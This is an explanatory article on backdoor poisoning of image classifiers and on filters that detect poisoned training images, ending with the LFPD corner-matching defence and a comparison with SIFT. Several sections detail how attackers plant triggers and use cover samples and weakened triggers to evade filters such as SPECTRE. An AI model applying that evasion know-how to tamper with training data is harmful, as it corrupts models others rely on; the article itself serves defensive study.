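# Detecting poisoned training images by matching local image features

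## Poisoned training images and filters that look for outliers

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Developers usually build one by training a neural network on thousands of labelled examples. Data poisoning is tampering with those examples to change how the trained model behaves. Because collecting and labelling images is slow and expensive, many organisations take them from outside sources they do not control, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research. A crowdsourced labeller or an insider in the data-collection team can slip in altered images. Defenders can search the training set for these images. Most search methods look for outliers, which are images unlike the rest, while a newer one matches small details between pairs of images.

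### A backdoor attack from start to finish

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that makes a model assign any image containing a certain pattern, called the trigger, to a class the attacker chose, called the target class. The model otherwise works normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this on American traffic signs, using triggers as plain as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign and speed limit signs as the target class.

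To plant such a backdoor, the attacker pastes a picture of a note onto some photographs of stop signs and changes their labels from "stop sign" to "speed limit". The attacker adds these altered images, called poisoned samples, to the training set and needs to do nothing more until the model is in use. The victim trains the network as usual, adjusting it to match as many of the labels as possible. The note is the consistent difference between the poisoned samples and the plain stop signs in the set, which are still labeled "stop sign", so the network learns a strong link between the note and the target class.

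At test time, anyone can stick a note on a real stop sign, and the model will probably classify it as a speed limit sign. Gu and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of less than 1% on images without a note, so a developer who checks the model on ordinary test photographs has little reason to suspect poisoning.

Researchers measure the size of such an attack by its poisoning rate and its effect by its attack success rate. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of training images. Some papers divide by the size of the target class instead, which gives a much larger figure for the same attack. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, usually excluding images that already belong to that class.

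The poisoning rate can be very low. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 poisoned samples to CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 small training images in each of ten classes. These samples equalled 5% of one class but only 0.5% of the whole set. The resulting model assigned close to 90% of triggered test images to the target class, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at the normal 92–93%.

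Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) poisoned a much smaller share of the training data in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They attacked a face recognition model trained on around 600,000 images, assuming the attacker knew nothing about the model or the other training data. With a picture of sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned samples (about 0.01% of the set) brought the attack success rate to around 90%. But rates this low do not always work. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the stop sign attack on a small traffic-sign dataset and could not plant the backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned.

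### Correct labels, cover samples and poisoning without a trigger

Anyone who looked at the poisoned samples from the stop sign attack would see stop signs with the wrong label. Nobody looks at every image in a large dataset, but an attacker can also remove this clue by leaving the labels correct. Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) tried this on German traffic signs in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*. The attacker starts with images that already belong to the target class and uses a second network to compute small changes that make each image harder to classify but leave the sign looking normal. The attacker then adds the trigger. Because the ordinary content of these images has become a poor guide to the label, the network relies more on the trigger. In their experiments, the attack success rate was between 83% and 91%, even with only 2%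 of the target class poisoned.

An attacker may also add cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label. *LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a Local-Feature-Powered Defense, considers attacks that use cover samples to reduce the difference between poisoned and clean images inside the trained model.

Other kinds of poisoning use no trigger. Cinà and colleagues separate indiscriminate attacks, which aim to raise the model's error on clean test images in general, from targeted attacks, which aim to make the model misclassify a few particular clean images. Neither kind requires the altered images to share a visible pattern, so a defence that searches for a shared pattern is mainly a defence against backdoors.

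### How an outlier filter works

A defender who uses an outlier filter expects poisoned images to differ from the clean images around them. The filter first turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation. The simplest representation is the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue. The filter then gives each image a score, which may be the distance from its representation to the average of its class or of the whole dataset, or an estimate of density, where an image with few close neighbours counts as unusual. Finally, the defender discards the images beyond a chosen threshold and trains the model on the rest.

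Setting the threshold usually requires a guess about the attacker. Tran and colleagues, for example, assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images in a class and discard one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring images. With a limit of 250, the filter discards 375 images from each class, and at least 125 of them are clean even if it removes every poisoned one.

Two rates show how well a filter performs. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake. Suppose that a class holds 1,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, and that a filter flags 70:

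| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean samples | 30 | 920 | 950 |

The true positive rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is 30 out of 950, or about 3%. Even with these rates, the ten poisoned samples that remain may be enough for the backdoor to work. When poison is rare, a filter with a low false positive rate can still remove far more clean images than poisoned ones. In a set of 50,000 images with 150 poisoned samples, a false positive rate of 3% means discarding about 1,500 clean images to remove at most 150 poisoned ones.

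Filters of this kind can work well against extreme poison. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, studied attacks without a trigger on linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks. When the attacker chose the poison points purely to do the greatest damage, the points ended up far from the genuine data, and filtering removed much of their effect. When the attacker only changed the labels of existing examples, the filter was far less effective, because each example did less damage but also differed less visibly from the genuine data.

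How far apart do poisoned and clean samples need to be? Tran and colleagues give a sufficient condition for filters that score images along the direction in which the data vary most. Let ε be the share of poisoned samples, let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and let Δ be the distance between the two groups' averages. A threshold that separates the groups almost completely exists if

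Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Δ must be about 11 times σ with 5% poison and about 35 times σ with 0.5%. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and a filter may succeed with a smaller gap. The form of the condition is more important than the constant. The rarer the poison, the larger the gap must be relative to the ordinary variation among images. Both the gap and the variation depend on the representation, so the same poisoned samples can be easy to find in one representation and impossible to find in another.

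### Why distance between whole images misses a small trigger

Chen, Liu and colleagues ran an early test of filtering on raw pixels in their 2017 work on face recognition. They averaged all the images in the poisoned training set and removed the 5% farthest from that average by Euclidean distance, which they considered a generous threshold for a practical filter. The filter removed none of the poisoned samples, and on a set of about 600,000 images it would have discarded about 30,000 clean ones.

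They ran the test on two attacks, and the result is more informative about one than the other. In the first attack, the poisoned samples were copies of a single face photograph, each with a little random noise, under another person's name. The filter has a 95% chance of keeping a photograph picked at random and will almost certainly keep its near-copies too, so one would expect it to catch none of them.

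The other attack blended sunglasses into many different faces. Every pixel *x* under the glasses became 0.2*k* + 0.8*x*, where *k* is the matching pixel in the picture of the sunglasses, which made the trigger hard to see. Elsewhere in the paper, 57 such images were enough for this attack. With that many in the dataset, throwing away 5% of it at random would catch about three on average and miss all of them only about one time in twenty. The pixel filter seems to have done no better than chance here. The test covers one dataset and one threshold, so it is best read as an early baseline and not as a measure of how current filters perform.

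The arithmetic of pixel distance explains the failure. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A sticker of 3 by 3 pixels changes 27 of them, less than 1%. Changing each of those by 100 levels, which is plainly visible, gives a squared distance from the original image of 27 × 100² = 270,000. Brightening the whole picture by 10 levels, which many people would barely notice, gives 3,072 × 10² = 307,200. Real photographs differ by much more than that in lighting, background and pose, so the sticker's contribution is too small to stand out from ordinary variation.

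Distance from an overall average also does not capture useful evidence from labels or from similarities between images. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" gets the same score as it would with the correct label. The copied face photographs were almost identical to each other, which is suspicious, but each was an unremarkable distance from the average.

Later experiments by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues more directly compared pixels with learned features, the numbers a trained neural network computes from an image before it assigns a label. They poisoned 10% of each class in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by adding a small pattern to images of one digit and labeling them as the next. They then split each class into two groups with the same automatic clustering method, using pixels in one test and learned features in the other. Clustering on learned features separated poisoned from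 clean images almost perfectly, while clustering on pixels sorted only 58.6% of images correctly, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

The pixel results varied widely between classes, and they improved to 90.8% when a third of each class was poisoned. Part of that success probably had little to do with the trigger, because a nine among zeros differs from them over much of the image, with or without a pattern in the corner.

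In the traffic-sign experiment of Schulth and colleagues, the attacker placed 50 km/h signs among 80 km/h signs. The two look much alike, so visible differences between the classes help a filter less. With a 3 by 3 sticker and a third of the class poisoned, clustering on pixels found 52% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 28% of the clean ones, while clustering on learned features found 91% and wrongly flagged 3%. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, the filter of Tran and colleagues worked on features from the network's later layers but could not detect the trigger from raw pixels.

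Since then, data filters have usually relied on learned features, but these filters don't stop every attack. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, judge them effective against many attacks that use a visible patch and changed labels, but find that many classical defences struggle when the trigger differs from image to image. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that existing defences work only for particular triggers, for high poisoning rates, or for defenders who have a large clean validation set (images known to be free of poison). They were proposing their own defence, so they had some interest in stressing the weaknesses of others.

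Another option is to keep working from the pixels but look for small distinctive places, such as corners, that appear in both of two images. Two photographs with the same planted sticker should match at the sticker even if everything around it is different. Guo, Demontis and colleagues built LFPD on that expectation.

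## How poisoned images can hide in a trained model's features

An attacker who supplies part of the training data can influence the learned features, because they come from a network trained on that data. This is a reason to return to pixels, even though learned features look much better in the experiments so far.

Most filters that use learned features assume that the poisoned and clean images in the target class form separate groups in those features, so the defender only has to find the smaller group. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this assumption latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

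### Two filters step by step

The filter of Tran and colleagues, called Spectral Signatures, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect training set.
2. Take all the images with one label and record each image's features, R(x), from a late layer of the network.
3. Subtract the average of these features, R̄, from each.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
5. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average along v.
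6. Discard the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on the rest.

The method depends on v pointing from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups' averages are Δ apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. Under the condition given earlier, Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε, this is at least 6(1 − ε)σ², or 5.7σ² with 5% poison. Neither group's own variance exceeds σ² in any direction, so the gap accounts for most of the variance along that line. The poisoned group is smaller, so it lies farther from the overall average and gets higher scores.

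Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. When Tran and colleagues added marked cars to the cat class, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose less, from 892 to 1,031.

In eight reported CIFAR-10 experiments with 250 poisoned samples each, the filter removed every poisoned sample in four and left 7 to 57 in the others. Even with 57 left, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2% after retraining, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. A filter can therefore miss some poisoned samples and still stop the attack, although this depends on the attack.

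Activation Clustering, from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, also trains on the suspect data and examines one label at a time. It takes features from the last hidden layer, compresses them to ten numbers per image, and sorts the images into two clusters with k-means, a method that places two centres and assigns each image to the nearer one. Because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, the defender needs another test to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three:

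- **Size.** With 15% of a class poisoned, the clusters usually split 85 to 15. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score is higher when two clusters describe the data well. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes scored more, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.
- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the removed images. Clean images should mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones should go to the class they came from.

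They judged retraining the most reliable option, though it requires another training run. The clustering also worked on classes with varied images. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, it sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. They saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade the method without control of the training process.

SPECTRE, another filter, which Hayase and colleagues proposed in 2021, is designed for classes whose clean images vary most in a direction unrelated to the trigger. It estimates the clean images' variation with statistics that a few outliers cannot distort, rescales the features so that this variation is equal in every direction, and then looks for images that still stand out. The estimate must resist outliers because, as *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows,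 an ordinary estimate includes the poisoned images, so rescaling also flattens the direction that sets them apart.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents SCAn, which uses a small clean dataset to learn how images of the same class normally differ, for example in lighting or pose, and then tests whether two groups explain a class better than one. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) presents Beatrix, which uses Gram matrices to record how strongly pairs of features occur together. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) presents CCA-UD, which clusters images by density and adds the features of a typical member of each cluster to benign images. If the network then misclassifies those images, the cluster is probably poisoned.

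### Why a trigger usually separates poisoned images

Tang and colleagues used German traffic signs to measure how heavily a network relies on a trigger. They added a small box as the trigger to 200 images from a single class and gave them the target label. These images made up 0.5% of the training set. The trained network assigned the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from that class, but also to 54.6% of triggered images from all classes. When the researchers pasted the box onto random images with no traffic sign, at least 98.7% received the target label, so the trigger alone was nearly enough to determine the label.

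Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why this separates the poisoned samples. The first is that the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. A stop sign with a note on it still looks like a stop sign, so the network can output "speed limit" only if its signal for the note is very strong, and this signal appears only in the poisoned samples. The second is that the network learns a shortcut from the note to "speed limit", so it doesn't need to represent those images like real speed limit signs. The explanations are compatible, and they treat both as intuitions that guided their design.

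Poisoned and clean features can be hard to separate even when the attacker makes no special effort to hide the poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a survey, notes that this happens with subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. An attacker who wants to hide the poison more reliably can make the trigger less predictive of the label.

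### How cover samples blur the separation

TaCT, the attack that Tang and colleagues designed, uses cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The attacker poisons images from one source class as usual and makes cover samples from a few other classes. If stop signs with a note on them are labeled "speed limit" but yield signs with the same note are still labeled "yield", the network has to combine the note with the rest of the picture.

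The attack needs few cover samples. With poisoned samples at 2% of the training set and cover samples at 0.1%, the network assigned 97.0% of triggered source-class images to the target class, but only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. Raising the cover samples to 1% lowered the second figure to 4.7% without weakening the attack. The poisoned and clean images now mixed together in a plot of the two main directions of variation, and silhouette scores no longer cleanly distinguished the target class from clean classes. This defeated Activation Clustering, and Tang and colleagues built SCAn in response.

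With TaCT, the network can still learn a fairly simple rule, that a trigger on the source class always means the target label. Qi and colleagues break this rule by adding the trigger to images from every class and choosing at random which get the target label and which keep their own. To fit these labels, the network has to use details of the individual images as well as the trigger, which should bring the poisoned samples closer to the clean ones in the learned features.

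But cover samples also train the network not to associate the trigger with the target class, so adding them lowers the attack success rate. Qi and colleagues compensate by using a weaker trigger in training than at test time. The full trigger then gives the network stronger evidence for the target class than any cover sample contained. They also vary the training trigger across images so that the poisoned samples are less likely to form a single cluster.

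Two attacks follow this plan. Adaptive-Blend uses a picture of Hello Kitty that covers the whole image. The attacker cuts the picture into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each training image at 15% opacity, then uses the whole picture at 20% opacity at test time. This attack uses one cover sample for each poisoned sample. Adaptive-Patch uses four small patches. Each training image gets one patch at 20% to 50% opacity, while a test image gets two at full opacity. Patches normally cause stronger separation than blended pictures, so Adaptive-Patch uses two cover samples for each poisoned one.

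### The test on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues compared these attacks with six earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned samples each time, or 0.3% of the training set. BadNets uses a visible patch, and Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image. ISSBA and Dynamic use triggers that differ from image to image. The clean-label attack keeps the correct labels on its poisoned samples. The table gives the attack success rate without a defence, followed by the share of poisoned samples that each filter removed, averaged over three runs.

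| Attack | Success rate | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
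| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE removed between 96.4% and 100% of the poisoned samples from the six earlier attacks, but only 6.9% from Adaptive-Blend and none from Adaptive-Patch. After filtering and retraining, the earlier attacks succeeded at most 7.7% of the time, while the two adaptive attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. Qi and colleagues set SPECTRE to discard one and a half times the true number of poisoned samples, so a wrong estimate of the amount of poison does not explain the failure.

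The older filters had trouble even with some ordinary attacks at this poisoning rate. Spectral Signatures removed 87.8% of the Dynamic samples, but the remaining 18 or so still gave the attack a 72.4% success rate after retraining. SCAn and SPECTRE did catch TaCT, however. Qi and colleagues found that TaCT's poisoned samples still formed a visible group when the network trained with standard data augmentation (random flips and crops).

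Qi and colleagues tested whether the cover samples or the weaker triggers hid the poison in Adaptive-Blend, again with 150 poisoned samples, and found that both contributed. SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison with no cover samples, 45.3% with 50, 37.1% with 100, and none with 200 or more. Adding cover samples also made the attack less effective, and its success rate without a defence fell to 56.5% with 450 of them. When the researchers kept the cover samples but used the same full trigger in training and testing, the attack success rate was only 52.1% and SPECTRE removed 28.0% of the poison.

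Using fewer poisoned samples was not enough to hide them. SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poisoned samples from an ordinary Blend attack that used only 50. When Qi and colleagues increased the number of poisoned samples in the adaptive attacks from 50 to 1,000 (2% of the CIFAR-10 training set), with cover samples in proportion, the samples were significantly less well hidden towards the upper end. The researchers attribute this to the trigger becoming so common that the network learns a strong signal for it despite the cover samples.

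Results vary more on other datasets and networks. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive ones, as it did on CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs it removed none of the adaptive poison, but it also removed none from the ordinary Blend, Dynamic and TaCT attacks, so its failure there is weak evidence that the adaptive design works. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) also found SPECTRE unreliable across datasets, against a different attack. Spectral Signatures, the older method, removed 43.0% of the Adaptive-Blend samples and 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch samples on the traffic signs. It also removed more than half of both on CIFAR-10 when the network was VGG-16 instead of the one in the main test.

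The poisoned samples also do not become identical to clean ones. Qi and colleagues still found a difference when they used labels showing which samples were poisoned to find the best dividing line between the two groups. A defender doesn't have those labels, but the remaining difference suggests that a better search of the same features might detect the poisoned samples.

### Detectors that follow an image through every layer

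Two methods from 2025 look for this difference across the whole network instead of in one late layer. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a poisoned image's features must move from one class to another. In the early layers, a stop sign with a note on it should lie near other stop signs, but by the last layer it should lie near speed limit signs, having moved farther than a real speed limit sign would.

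To measure this, TED-LaST sorts clean images by their distance from the new image at each layer and records how far down the list the first image of the predicted class appears. It gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well, then compares the sequence of ranks with those of clean images in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it reached F1 scores of 93.7% against Adaptive-Blend and 92.9% against Adaptive-Patch. On German traffic signs, it reached 96.7% and 98.0%. The F1 score combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned. Mo and colleagues also tested harder attacks in which one trigger leads to different target classes, and the F1 score on CIFAR-10 fell to 87.9% for the most complex one.

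TED-LaST needs 200 clean images per class, or 2,000 for CIFAR-10. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to five per class. It estimates a "tube" around each class's clean features at every layer and gives an image the worst possible rank at any layer where it falls outside the tube. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a poisoned image gets a more suspicious score than a clean one. On CIFAR-10, TED++ scored 0.996 for Adaptive-Patch, 0.931 for Adaptive-Blend and 1.0 for TaCT. TED, the earlier method that both improve on, scored 0.864, 0.623 and 0.686 with the same five images per class.

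These results are good evidence that the adaptive attacks leave traces in the model's features, but weaker evidence that a defender could clean a training set this way. Both methods screen images that arrive after training, when the attacker uses the full trigger, which should be easier to detect than the faint, partial triggers in the training set.

A detector's precision also depends on the proportion of images that are poisoned. Mo and colleagues tested equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, and their CIFAR-10 figures for Adaptive-Blend imply a true positive rate of about 93% and a false positive rate of about 6%. If poisoned images were as rare as in Qi and colleagues' test, a detector with those rates would flag about 3,000 clean images along with 140 poisoned ones.

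### What cover samples leave in the images

Cover samples change what the network learns, but each one has to carry the trigger to do this. If an attacker adds 150 cover samples to 150 poisoned ones, 300 images contain parts of the trigger. For a method that compares images in pairs, this raises the number of pairs in which both images contain part of the trigger from 11,175 to 44,850. Adaptive-Patch, with 450 such images, produces about 101,000 such pairs.

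Not all of these pairs will be useful. Two training images from Adaptive-Blend share about four of the sixteen pieces on average, all of them faint, and two from Adaptive-Patch carry the same patch only about a quarter of the time. But the shared parts are in the pixels whatever the network learns, so the cover samples give more images to a defender who can match those parts without using the network's features.

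## Scoring the similarity of two images by matching corners

LFPD uses corners to choose which small areas of two images to compare, because the location and appearance of any trigger they share are unknown. It finds ten corners in each image, compares the pixels around each corner in one image with those around each corner in the other, and counts the close matches. This count is the pair's similarity score, which LFPD uses to train a model that places similar images near each other.

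In computer vision, a keypoint is a spot, such as a corner, that a program can find again in another image of the same thing. A descriptor is a list of numbers describing the area around a keypoint.

### Picking ten corners

Guo and colleagues first convert each image to grey, because their corner detector needs a single brightness value for each pixel. Different colours can become the same grey. With the usual weights of about 30% for red, 59% for green and 11% for blue, a red of level 255 and a green of level 130 both become a grey of about 76. A chequered trigger in those two colours would be obvious to a person but would have no corners in the grey image.

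The corner detector comes from *Good Features to Track* (Shi and Tomasi, 1994), a paper on following points from one video frame to the next. It defines a good point as one that a tracker can follow accurately. A small window on a blank wall looks the same wherever it moves, so a tracker cannot measure how far it has gone. Moving the window across a straight edge changes its contents, but moving it along the edge changes them so little that image noise may hide the difference (*interest points*, Duke University course notes). At a corner, moving the window in any direction changes its contents.

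To measure this, take a window around a pixel, with grey levels g(x, y), and shift it u pixels to the right and v pixels down. The change is

κ(u, v) = Σ (g(x, y) − g(x + u, y + v))²,

where the sum runs over all the pixels in the window. Let p be the step in grey level from a pixel to its right-hand neighbour, and q the step to the pixel below. For small shifts,

κ(u, v) ≈ Au² + 2Buv + Cv²,

with A = Σp², B = Σpq and C = Σq². These sums form a 2 by 2 matrix M, the structure tensor, with A and C on the diagonal and B in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are

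λ = (A + C)/2 ± √(((A − C)/2)² + B²).

The larger eigenvalue approximates how much the window changes when it shifts one pixel in the direction of greatest change, and the smaller eigenvalue does the same for the direction of least change. The table gives both for 5-by-5-pixel windows with dark pixels at level 0 and bright pixels at level 100.

| Window | A | B | C | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue |
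|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Corner of a bright square | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

On the vertical edge, one pixel in each of the five rows is 100 levels darker than its right-hand neighbour, so A is 5 × 100². The corner has three brightness steps to the right and three down, at different pixels, so A and C are equal and B is zero. The diagonal edge also has large values of A and C, but its smaller eigenvalue is zero because sliding the window along the edge doesn't change its contents. Only the corner has two large eigenvalues.

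The detector finds more than corners. Shi and Tomasi point out that speckled textures, or any other pattern that a tracker can follow reliably, can also produce two large eigenvalues. A finely detailed trigger can therefore produce keypoints even if it contains no right angles.

Shi and Tomasi accept a window if its smaller eigenvalue exceeds a threshold. OpenCV's *Shi-Tomasi Corner Detector & Good Features to Track* gives the older Harris detector's score as λ₁λ₂ − k(λ₁ + λ₂)², where λ₁ and λ₂ are the eigenvalues and k is a constant. Guo and colleagues set no threshold and keep the ten pixels where the smaller eigenvalue is highest, so even a plain image yields ten keypoints, however weak. In a busy image, strong corners in the scenery can keep the trigger's corners out of the top ten.

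Several of the ten keypoints could also sit on a single corner. The eigenvalues come from sums over a window, so they change little from one pixel to the next, and the pixels around a strong corner all score highly. In one experiment, Shi and Tomasi kept their chosen points apart by not letting any two windows overlap. Guo and colleagues mention no minimum spacing, and they enlarge the CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to 192 by 192 pixels, which spreads each corner over more pixels.

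### Comparing the corners

LFPD's descriptor is the square of 20 by 20 pixels centred on the keypoint, stored as 400 grey values. For each of the ten keypoints in the first image, LFPD computes the distance from its window to all ten windows in the second. It accepts a match if the nearest window is less than half as far away as the second nearest. For example, it accepts a match if the two smallest distances are 300 and 800, a ratio of 0.375, but rejects it if they are 500 and 800, a ratio of 0.625.

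This rule is called the ratio test. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, explains why it works better than a fixed limit on distance. Some descriptors are much more distinctive than others, so a distance that is small for one keypoint may be ordinary for another. A correct match should be much closer than the best wrong one, but a wrong match usually has other wrong matches at about the same distance.

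Lowe tested the rule on a database of 40,000 keypoints. Rejecting every match with a ratio above 0.8 removed 90% of the false matches and less than 5% of the correct ones. LFPD's limit of 0.5 is stricter, but Lowe's percentages don't apply to it because he used a different descriptor and far more candidates. The second-nearest of 40,000 keypoints shows roughly how close a wrong match can get. With ten candidates, one window may be much closer than the other nine by chance.

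The similarity score increases with the number of accepted matches. Guo and colleagues appear to divide that number by 10, which would give a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Dividing by 10 would not change which pairs are most similar, since every image has ten keypoints.

LFPD then sets many of the scores to zero. Clean images from different classes, such as cats and dogs, can share small details, and Guo and colleagues don't want those details to influence training. For each pair of different classes, they find the highest score between clean images in a clean validation set, and they set any score that doesn't exceed it to zero. Suppose the best match between a clean airplane and a clean cat scores 0.3. A poisoned sample labelled "airplane" and a cover sample labelled "cat" then need at least four matching corners to keep their score. Adding more images to the validation set can raise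 this maximum but can't lower it.

Guo and colleagues define these limits for images with different labels. They don't explain what limit applies to two images with the same label, although two poisoned samples normally both carry the target label.

### Raw windows compared with SIFT

LFPD does not use SIFT, the Scale-Invariant Feature Transform, which Lowe designed to match keypoints between different views of an object. SIFT works as follows:

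1. Blur the image by increasing amounts and subtract each version from the next. Keep a pixel if its value is higher or lower than those of all 26 neighbours, which are the eight around it and nine in each adjacent blur level. The blur level gives the keypoint a size.
2. Discard keypoints with low contrast and those on straight edges. In one 233 by 189 pixel photograph, this reduced 832 candidates to 536.
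3. Find the main direction in which brightness changes around the keypoint, and measure everything else relative to that direction.
4. Divide the surroundings into a 4 by 4 grid. In each cell, add up the strength of the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.
5. Scale the 128 numbers to a total length of 1, reduce any above 0.2 to 0.2, and scale them again.

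These steps let SIFT match two copies of a pattern after changes that would separate their raw windows:

| Difference between the two copies | Raw 20 by 20 window | SIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | No effect | No effect |
| Brightness | Distance grows | No effect |
| Contrast | Distance grows | No effect |
| Rotation | Pixels no longer line up | Step 3 compensates |
| Size | Pixels no longer line up | Step 1 compensates |
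| Slight distortion | Pixels no longer line up | The grid cells tolerate small shifts |

For example, brightening one copy by 30 levels puts the raw windows √400 × 30 = 600 apart, even though the pattern is the same. The SIFT descriptor doesn't change, because step 4 uses only differences between neighbouring pixels. A brightness change affects the descriptor only if it pushes pixels to pure white or black.

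Lowe also warns that matching patches pixel by pixel is very sensitive to small misalignments. He cites experiments by Edelman, Intrator and Poggio on computer models of objects turned by 20 degrees. A program recognised 35% of the objects when it compared brightness changes at fixed positions, and 94% when it allowed those changes to shift slightly. The test didn't use raw pixels, but it shows how much tolerating small shifts can help.

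Raw windows may still be good enough for some triggers. If an attacker pastes the same digital patch into every image at the same size and angle, LFPD has exact copies to match. Photographs of a real note on real stop signs would differ in lighting, size and angle, so SIFT would have a clear advantage.

SIFT may find few keypoints in very small images. Lowe reports about 2,000 in a typical image of 500 by 500 pixels. At the same density, a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels would have about eight, and enlarging it adds no real detail. *SIFT-Graph* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses SIFT keypoints on CIFAR-10 and other small-image datasets. It combines their descriptors with a neural network's features to resist adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters slightly at test time to cause an error. Its results don't show how well SIFT would find poisoned training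 images.

Both methods describe only parts of an image. LFPD's ten windows cover at most 4,000 of the 36,864 pixels in an enlarged CIFAR-10 image, or about 11%. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Principled Design of Image Representation*, consider such gaps a serious weakness in image forensics, where a forger may have altered any region. They also note that changes too small to see can remove SIFT-like keypoints or create new ones.

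### Counting matches in image search

In *PageRank for Product Image Search*, Jing and Baluja (2008) used matched keypoints to measure the similarity of images in search results. None of the first five images in Google's results for "McDonalds" had the yellow "M" as its main subject, but the logo appeared somewhere in many of the results, sometimes small, tilted or in an unusual colour. They treated this repetition as a sign of what the images had in common, without telling the program what the logo looked like. A defender looking for an unknown trigger faces a similar problem.

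One SIFT-based measure of the similarity of two images is the number of keypoints they share divided by the average number of keypoints in the two. If one image has 300 keypoints, the other has 500, and they share 40, the similarity is 40/400 = 0.1. If every image has ten keypoints, the similarity is the number of shared keypoints divided by 10, which appears to be the formula LFPD uses.

Jing and Baluja counted matches only after checking that they were geometrically consistent. Lowe used a similar check for object recognition, requiring at least three matches that agreed on an object's position, size and angle. Several wrong matches are unlikely to agree on all of these by chance. Guo and colleagues describe no such check, so matches count equally whether or not they are consistent with each other. For a patch pasted at a fixed size and angle, it would be enough to check that every corner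 of the patch moves by the same amount from one image to the other.

The search engine then ranked images with a method based on PageRank, which gives an image a high rank if it resembles other highly ranked images. Choosing the images with the most matches gave too little variety. For "Monet Paintings", it returned only versions of one Renoir painting of Monet in his garden, because they all matched each other. A defender, however, would want to find a tight group like this, since images with the same trigger might form one, although harmless copies of a single photograph would too.

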